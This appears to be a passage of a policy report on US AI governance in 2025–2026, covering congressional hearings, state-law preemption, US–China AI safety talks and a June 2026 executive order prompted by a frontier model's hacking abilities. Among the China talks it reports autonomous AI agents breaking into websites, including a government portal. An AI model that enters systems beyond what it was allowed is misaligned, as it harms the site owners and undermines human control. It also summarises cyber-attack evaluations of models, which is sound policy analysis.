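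| Comments on a draft bill | Correcting or changing the text | Rarely anything, until the administration takes a public position |
| Legislative recommendation | Setting out the law the president wants | Normally the full text |

Public hearings often lead to private discussions. When senators asked Kratsios to support their AI bills, he usually offered to "work with" them. That offer commits him to very little, and the public can't easily find out what he or his staff later said about the bills' text.

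### The Senate hearing of September 2025

The senators asked about electricity bills, water, copyright, political bias in chatbots and exports of American technology. None asked what the government would do if a model escaped its developer's control. The questions closest to frontier risk were about testing, biosecurity and CAISI.

John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, asked how advanced the evaluation of AI models was. Kratsios answered that it was "certainly not advanced enough". His top priority for NIST was applying metrology, the science of measurement, to AI models. He thought people were too quick to debate what to test for when nobody had fully worked out how to test. If NIST could establish sound methods, each agency or industry could use them for its own evaluations.

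This order of work is reasonable for a measurement agency, since a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look safe. But it put off the question of which abilities the government should look for and what it should do if it found them.

Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, raised biosecurity. Kratsios said that several agencies had built the capacity to test language models for some biological risks. He then discussed the "huge opportunity" to use AI for discoveries in biology, which he considered more important.

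Members of both parties wanted to establish CAISI in law, which would make it harder for a future administration to close it or change its mission. Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, planned to join Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in reintroducing a bill that would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards. Kratsios told Young he would "love to see more there and work with you on it". Cantwell asked him in writing whether he could commit to supporting a law under which CAISI would develop voluntary standards and testbeds for frontier models and national security. He replied by citing the Action Plan's testbeds for farming, transport and healthcare and promised to work with her on legislation about NIST, but he didn't mention CAISI or frontier models.

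He was much more direct about state laws. He told Ted Cruz that a "patchwork" of state rules hurt innovation and favoured large technology companies, which can afford "armies of lawyers". He said the administration was looking closely at preemption and wanted to work with Congress on it.

The Action Plan proposed denying federal AI funds to states whose AI laws were too restrictive. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, asked who would decide which laws were too restrictive. Kratsios said the agencies that ran the funding programmes would decide. Peters then asked for a commitment that Michigan wouldn't lose money over its laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation. Kratsios said he had no control over other agencies' budgets. This was accurate, but it meant he couldn't tell Peters how the policy he was presenting would apply to Michigan.

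Hickenlooper also asked whether a national AI law should include basic duties such as periodic risk assessments and disclosures to users. Kratsios preferred rules for particular uses, written by the regulators who already oversee them, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical diagnosis and the Transportation Department for self-driving cars. He pointed to the European Union as a warning against a single broad law. His approach works well when a product has a clear use, but a frontier model can have thousands of uses, and some of its risks arise before anyone has chosen a use for it. A sector regulator may have no authority over how a developer trains or secures the model.

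Kratsios made one announcement at the hearing that the public could check, which was that OSTP's request for information on federal rules would come out "very shortly". It appeared 16 days later. Hickenlooper asked in writing for a yes or no on whether the White House would need new executive orders to carry out the plan. Kratsios replied only that OSTP was coordinating work on the plan and on the president's orders. Trump signed a new order on state AI laws in December.

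### The House hearing of January 2026

Kratsios next testified on 14 January 2026, before the House Science Committee's research subcommittee. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the committee's briefing paper for the hearing, links the hearing to the committee's plans to renew the National AI Initiative Act. Kratsios had praised that law in September as an example of cooperation, because Congress had used it to put much of a 2019 Trump order into statute.

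By then the main issue was the December order, which had directed Kratsios and David Sacks to recommend a national AI standard to Congress. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked what guardrails the administration had in mind. According to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, Kratsios explained why the administration wanted a national standard and noted that the order exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state purchases of AI. He said he expected to work with Congress "over the next weeks and months", but didn't say what the standard would cover or when the recommendations would be ready.

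The order was only five weeks old, so he may not have had a text to describe. But members were being asked to support preemption before they knew which federal protections, if any, would replace the state laws. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to Congress blocking state protections without passing any of its own. She also believed the order was unconstitutional, and she told Kratsios that the Action Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI".

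Kratsios repeated his argument that a patchwork of laws helps big companies most. The sharpest exchange in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), an account of the hearing, was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had recently made it produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Lofgren asked whether agencies were still paying for it. Kratsios said he had no personal involvement in the purchase. He declined to say whether he had recently discussed the matter with the president or the Justice Department, because his discussions as an adviser are confidential.

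Obernolte and Kratsios both supported CAISI. Obernolte praised its report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and said his forthcoming Great American AI Act would give the centre a statutory basis. Kratsios welcomed the change from the former AI Safety Institute to CAISI. He also defended a revision of NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. He argued that political rhetoric devalues a measurement agency's work.

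Democrats questioned whether the agencies had the people and money to do that work. GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reports that they asked how staff turnover would affect the plan. Haley Stevens of Michigan objected to the administration's proposal to cut NIST's 2026 budget by $325 million and eliminate 500 jobs in its laboratory programme. Roll Call reported that a compromise spending bill before the Senate would reject the cut.

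### How the preemption proposal reached Congress

Supporters of preemption had already lost once, in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for their federal broadband money left for purposes other than building networks. The recommendations from Kratsios and Sacks were the part of the order that could lead to a statute.

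The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, just over three months after the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the framework's central aim, a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, welcomed the framework's urgency.

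On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing it as a bill. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the draft would also have put existing federal AI programmes into statute. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that it would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until fiscal year 2035.

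People who wanted stronger rules criticized the draft. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the provision in court to get state measures struck down.

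On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations, or calculations, to train a model. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

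Trahan then began to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline that would turn its preemption clause into a "floor", so that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

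| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | State AI laws, for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | The authors introduced a bill in July |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Trahan was rewriting it |
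| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | She had not released the full text |

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry as facing that Congress after a series of setbacks.

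The recommendations seem to have had little influence on this legislation. Obernolte was already planning his own bill in January, when Kratsios had no specific proposals yet. The framework may have helped some Republicans agree on a position, but the House proposals became narrower after it came out, and by November the leading Democratic author wanted to protect stronger state laws.

The administration may have had more effect on the states. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that the White House was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days,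 and given whistleblowers a right to sue. A state House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original by xAI and the Justice Department. A letter or a lawsuit could put pressure on a state without a vote in Congress, though Colorado may have had other reasons to revise its law, and Utah's senators may have had their own objections to HB 286. Neither the letter nor the lawsuit came from OSTP.

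### The arguments over preemption

The most common argument for preemption is the cost of obeying many different laws. At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States might also define AI products differently. He argued that small businesses suffer most and that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult.

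Fiefia answers that state lawmakers are already coordinating their bills to avoid a patchwork. The argument about small companies is also much weaker against frontier safety laws aimed at the largest developers than against broad laws on AI products. HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act both use the threshold of 10^26 operations, and HB 286 reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Few start-ups would reach either level.

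CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure is CCIA's own assumption. CCIA's analysis also found that states had introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, which supports the claim that companies have many laws to follow but doesn't show how many of those laws conflict.

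Another argument for a federal law is that some AI risks cross state borders. If a frontier model helps someone attack a bank or make a pathogen, the victims may live anywhere. Obernolte wants the federal government to define its own "lane" first and leave the rest to the states. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but would still make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and have states handle matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

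Lofgren objected in January that Congress might stop states from regulating AI without setting rules of its own, and the three-year freeze made this concern more urgent. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Supporters can answer that three years is much shorter than the ten that the Senate rejected, and that Congress could act sooner if a serious risk appeared. That answer is more convincing if one expects Congress to act quickly, but by December it had considered several proposals without passing one.

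Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. If the federal law were strong enough, he argues, companies would have a common standard and courts could resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way. A floor like Trahan's would fit this approach, since it wouldn't punish a state for going further. For the industry, though, a floor could leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place, because each state could still add stricter rules. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required faster incident reports but fewer audits than the federal law, the two would be hard to rank.

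There is a separate dispute about who has the power to preempt state laws. Butler argues that the president has no authority to eliminate them. Defenders of the December order can reply that it has the Justice Department challenge state laws in court and attaches conditions to federal money, but doesn't repeal any laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's original AI act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the authority to preempt state laws too. In late November, Broadband Breakfast said that none of these executive measures was a statute, and it was still asking whether a court would rule on them before Congress wrote one.

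### AI incidents and closed briefings

A frontier AI incident would call for a closed briefing. Members of Congress would want to know which systems the model had reached, whether the developer had stopped it and whether other developers had the same weakness. Answering these questions in public could help an attacker, and the company might not yet know the answers. Closed briefings leave little public record, so it is easier to see how members prepare for an incident than what officials tell them about one.

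In November 2026, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members had joined, and that its chairs were Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. If an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress on a response.

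This would give members a source of information besides the White House, though a limited one. A caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas, so it would depend on companies and agencies to voluntarily share what they know, just when a company may have the most reason to say little.

Committees have stronger powers, and Democrats have signalled that their 2027 oversight agenda will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It isn't clear which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. With a special panel, OSTP could deal with a single set of members who follow frontier AI closely, but without one, Kratsios may face several committees that each ask about a different part of the problem.

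### Speeches outside Washington

Kratsios spoke at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, in January 2026, shortly before the House hearing. At the hearing, he did not say what a national standard on state AI laws would contain or give a date for it, although he was speaking to the members who would have to enact it. This suggests that the administration had not yet settled on a standard, so the CES speech may have changed little on state AI laws.

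At the India AI summit in February 2026, the United States voiced opposition to global AI governance, restating existing policy. Kratsios had already taken this position at the UN Security Council in 2025, and repeated it to Senator Hickenlooper in written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee. Hickenlooper had asked whether he supported strong American engagement in six international bodies, including the UN, the G7 and the OECD, and how he would rank them. Kratsios didn't rank them, and wrote that the administration would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In January he told the House that officials were continuing to "push back" at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere.

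The administration objects to international control, but not to all international rules. At the Senate hearing, Kratsios said he wanted the United States to lead the world in technical standards, especially for evaluating models. He cited a Chinese plan for a global AI organisation in Shanghai as a reason to move quickly. He also hoped that other countries would build on American chips, models and applications, and that allied companies could supply parts of the package.

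Under this approach, American standards would spread through exports and technical committees, which could produce common tests for frontier models without a treaty. But countries that don't buy American technology, especially China, have little reason to follow American safety standards. Some risks would require an agreement with China, and the administration was willing to negotiate directly on those.

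### The talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms, but the White House used Trump's preferred phrase, "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry used "AI". The White House claimed that both leaders had accepted Trump's phrase, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

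An incident channel would help each government find out quickly whether an apparent attack was deliberate. OpenAI admitted that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If similar agents entered Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might suspect the American government. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said a hotline would be a step in the right direction, because it was unclear how either country would reassure the other in such a case.

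Chinese AI agents could also cause a similar problem. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) describes how, in October, security researchers in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some unintended web browsing but found no evidence of deliberate targeting. A foreign government would have struggled to check that explanation without someone to call.

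The channel's usefulness will depend on details that the September agreement left open. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked what would count as an incident. It could mean a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. He also asked who would answer at each end. An official who understands AI but can't reach the military or the intelligence services might be of little help in a crisis. The title of *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before they need the line.

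Officials expected to work on the details at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent, the treasury secretary, also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would have brought the talks close to CAISI's work. Trump told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want them to put the United States behind. He also said China had none, but China has complex rules on how companies and the public may use AI.

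Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent described a more specific result the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

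If both governments hold to it, this commitment is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent announced it in a television interview, and his words could mean that a human would approve a target an AI system had selected, or merely that a human could stop an attack already under way. He didn't explain which actions count as major or how either country could check the other's compliance.

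The September agreement changed American policy modestly by committing the administration to a standing line of communication with China, its main rival. This doesn't conflict with the administration's rejection of global governance, because neither country gave an outside body any authority over its developers. The public statements from Shenzhen restated principles but did not show that the line was working. The two governments also remained at odds over technology. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

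Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke for the United States on these talks before and after the summit. OSTP may have advised in private, but Bessent told the public what the two presidents had agreed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

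## How did one AI model lead to the executive order of June 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public because of how well it could find and exploit software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became a leading figure in AI policy that month. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had planned to sign an almost identical text on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin.

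### What Anthropic claimed and what others measured

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. The company claimed that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

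Anthropic described three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. Developers had already fixed these flaws, so Anthropic could safely publish them. It withheld the details of many others until fixes were ready, so outsiders could not verify much of the total.

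Anthropic gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their job was to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also said it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gives the model a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged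 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a step up in hacking ability, but didn't cover the company's count of flaws in widely used software.

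Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding flaws from developing exploits for them. On an index of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's partners were spending far more on the search. In curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already checked heavily, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

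Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, nine days after Trump signed the order. Officials may have had their own classified assessments, but the public evidence available when he signed it was mainly Anthropic's claims and the British tests.

### From warnings to a draft

Vance and Bessent questioned technology executives about AI security a week before Anthropic released Mythos, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The call included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies, and dealt partly with how to respond to cyber attacks.

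On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury and warned them about the new risks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks". The Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector, which helps explain why it took the lead.

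On 17 April, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both sides described the meeting as productive. Relations had been poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let it use the company's technology for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with Bessent's thinking, who said Bessent accepted that Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play here".

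Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was also seeking wider access to Mythos for its own use at the time of the meeting. On 30 April the administration blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing to more organisations, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Officials were now influencing who could use a company's model, but they had no settled procedure for such decisions.

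The drafting took place mostly out of public view. According to press reports that Horizon cites, ONCD led the drafting, Wiles pushed for a voluntary framework, and the National Security Council's cyber staff were less central. The order's text fits the reported roles of ONCD and Wiles, since it requires the lead agencies to consult the White House chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director".

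Late on 19 May, the White House shared a draft with companies. Some early descriptions of it were wrong. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cited unnamed sources who expected ONCD to get 60 days to develop a cybersecurity framework. The draft that later leaked gives that deadline to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which consult ONCD and other offices. Mitchell's sources were right that the order wouldn't settle how to contain a dangerous model. Neither the draft nor the signed order specifies what happens if the government's tests find one.

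### The withdrawal on 21 May

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it," which he didn't name, and because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

Anonymous officials have described what changed Trump's mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the former AI czar, called Trump on the morning of the ceremony. One official complained that Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, says instead that Sacks raised the industry's concerns with Trump the night before. He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Cai (2026), in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive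 order*, cites a senior White House official who attributed the last concern to Sacks.

SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Politico report that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the order, as Sacks reportedly did, while OpenAI supported it. Other reports gave a simpler explanation, that the top AI executives couldn't attend the ceremony and planned to send deputies. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation".

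Sacks's influence is plausible but not certain. Trump's public explanation matches the argument about China that Sacks reportedly made, but Trump had made similar arguments about regulation before, and officials who had worked on the order had a reason to blame somebody outside their group.

Trump also faced pressure to sign the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a faction in the administration, reportedly including Bessent, that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the order to go ahead. Days before the planned ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives sent him a letter calling for mandatory testing of advanced models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a split between the technology leaders around Trump and much of his political movement.

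The main argument for waiting was that even voluntary review has drawbacks. A developer that takes part may release its model later than a competitor that doesn't, and officials who help choose which companies get early access can favour some over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept these drawbacks but think the threat justifies them. They argue that cancelling the order wouldn't keep the government out of AI, because officials would go on seeking access to models privately and on terms that varied from case to case. The decisions about Mythos in April support their point.

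### How the signed order differs from the draft

Politico published the draft on 22 May. Trump attended a small meeting on the order's next steps on 1 June, according to a Politico report cited by The Washington Times (2026). He signed the order in private the next day. The table compares the leaked draft with the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

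| Part of the order | What it does | Change from draft to signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Sets a policy of promoting AI and security together with the private sector | Minor wording |
| Section 2(a) and (b) | Gives priority to defending military and national security systems | None |
| Section 2(c) | Tells CISA to issue directives for civilian systems and help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | Minor wording |
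| Section 2(d) | Creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | None |
| Section 2(e) and (f) | Looks for grant money and expands the hiring of cyber specialists | Minor wording |
| Section 3, opening | Lists the agencies that lead the work on frontier models and those they consult | Adds the commerce secretary above the director of NIST |
| Section 3(a) | Creates classified tests and lets the NSA director decide which models the framework covers | None |
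| Section 3(b) | Creates a voluntary framework for early government access to models | Reduces the maximum access period from 90 days to 30 |
| Section 3(c) | Rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing | None |
| Section 4 | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |
| Section 5 | Protects existing legal powers and creates no new right to sue | Minor wording |

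The order therefore has two substantive changes, both in Section 3. The shorter access period matters more to companies. It runs before a developer gives a model to its other "trusted partners", so the longer period could have delayed even a limited release by three months. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The other change, adding the commerce secretary, puts a cabinet member between the lead agencies and NIST but doesn't give Commerce a lead role.

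Some press coverage made the two texts look more different than they are. The Washington Times described the clause on hiring cyber specialists as new, but it was also in the leaked draft.

Analysts described the signed order differently. BGR calls it "scaled-back", and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) emphasises the shorter access period. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) both call the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes some concessions but finds that the "core architecture" survived.

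BGR's analysis contains both views. Sean Cooksey, a managing director there and Vance's former counsel, considers the order "substantially the same" as earlier drafts. He thinks Sacks may have prevailed on the delay but lost overall. The texts support Cooksey's view. The opponents got a much shorter access period, but the government still tests models in secret, sets the threshold for covered frontier models and helps choose who gets early access.

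The order still carries the risk that Sacks reportedly warned about. Section 3(c) prevents officials from treating the order as authority for a licensing system, but a later president could replace the order with a stricter one, or Congress could make the review mandatory. The draft that Sacks reportedly opposed contained the same sentence on licensing. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that after the signing he publicly praised the order for expressly forbidding a new licensing system. The shorter access period may have satisfied him, or he may have chosen to support a decision he could no longer stop.

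### How much of the order came from Mythos?

The order doesn't mention Anthropic or its model Mythos, and some of its ideas predate the model. The AI Action Plan had already assigned CAISI to test frontier models with their developers, and Commerce had signed testing agreements with several of them before the draft order appeared. Frazier and Rozenshtein see the order's review process as largely an extension of those agreements. The administration would probably have continued some form of voluntary testing even if Anthropic had never announced Mythos.

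The model's influence is easier to see in the order's subject and its choice of agencies. The Action Plan covered biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as cyber attacks, but the June order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities alone. The order also gives the Treasury two major jobs, whereas the Action Plan relied much more on Commerce. These choices fit the concerns officials discussed with banks and technology companies in April.

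The timing also suggests that Mythos played a role. In mid-May, *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that the administration had treated government testing as an obstacle to AI progress but was now showing interest in it, "albeit inconsistently and ambiguously". The paper cited recent meetings between senior White House staff and AI executives as one sign of the change. Mythos seems to have given officials who already worried about security a concrete example that bankers and cabinet members could understand. Other causes are possible, since rival models were also improving. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend in cyber ability.

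### Advisers with industry ties

Sacks was co-chair of PCAST when he reportedly intervened. Neither the draft nor the final order gave PCAST a task. Sacks's influence in this case seems to have come from his personal access to Trump, not from any power of the council.

That access raises a conflict-of-interest objection. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and technology investors can gain or lose money when the government changes the rules for AI companies. The same concern applies to PCAST members such as Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, was one of Anthropic's first partners in Project Glasswing. A private call makes the problem worse because nobody with a different view can answer the adviser's claims. Frazier and Rozenshtein object to a system in which policy depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last", though they don't accuse Sacks of seeking personal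 gain.

The administration defended its decisions on policy grounds, with Trump citing competition with China. The White House didn't immediately respond when Gizmodo asked about the withdrawal. Trump's explanation and Sacks's later praise for the order don't address the concern about financial interests.

There is a reasonable case for listening to such advisers, since an order that depends on voluntary cooperation will fail if companies refuse to take part. There were also commercial interests on both sides of the debate. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, and Anthropic's warnings drew attention to a product it was selling to partners. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that would favour it.

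This makes it hard to solve the problem by excluding everyone with a stake in AI. A written process would help more, although a president could still take phone calls outside it. If advisers had to submit their objections by a deadline and disclose their relevant investments, officials could check the claims before the president decided.

### The companion memorandum

Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June, three days after the order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The order deals mainly with cyber defence and access to new models, while the memorandum covers how the military and intelligence agencies buy, use and protect AI. It replaces National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's directive on the same subject.

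The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and buy them from several suppliers. It also requires their AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system. Agencies must prioritize research on these qualities, which also matter for keeping frontier models under human control outside the military.

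Other provisions limit the power of AI companies. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These rules seem to respond to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although the memorandum doesn't name the company. They would make it harder for a developer to enforce its own safety limits after selling a model to the military.

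The administration argues that elected leaders and military commanders, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. The memorandum requires respect for the Constitution and privacy law, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring it. Civil liberties advocates doubt that this is enough. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the text only "pays lip service" to these protections. Outsiders can't fully judge the dispute because the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

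### What OSTP was given

Kratsios's role in the June order is narrower than Horizon's guide suggests. The signed text mentions the science adviser only in Section 3, which requires the lead agencies to consult him on the classified tests and the voluntary framework, and the NSA director to consult him on which models to cover. He has no role in the directives to federal agencies, the Treasury's clearinghouse or the hiring programme.

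NSPM-11 gives him more to do. The deadlines in the table run from 5 June.

| Task in NSPM-11 | Who leads | Science adviser's role | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
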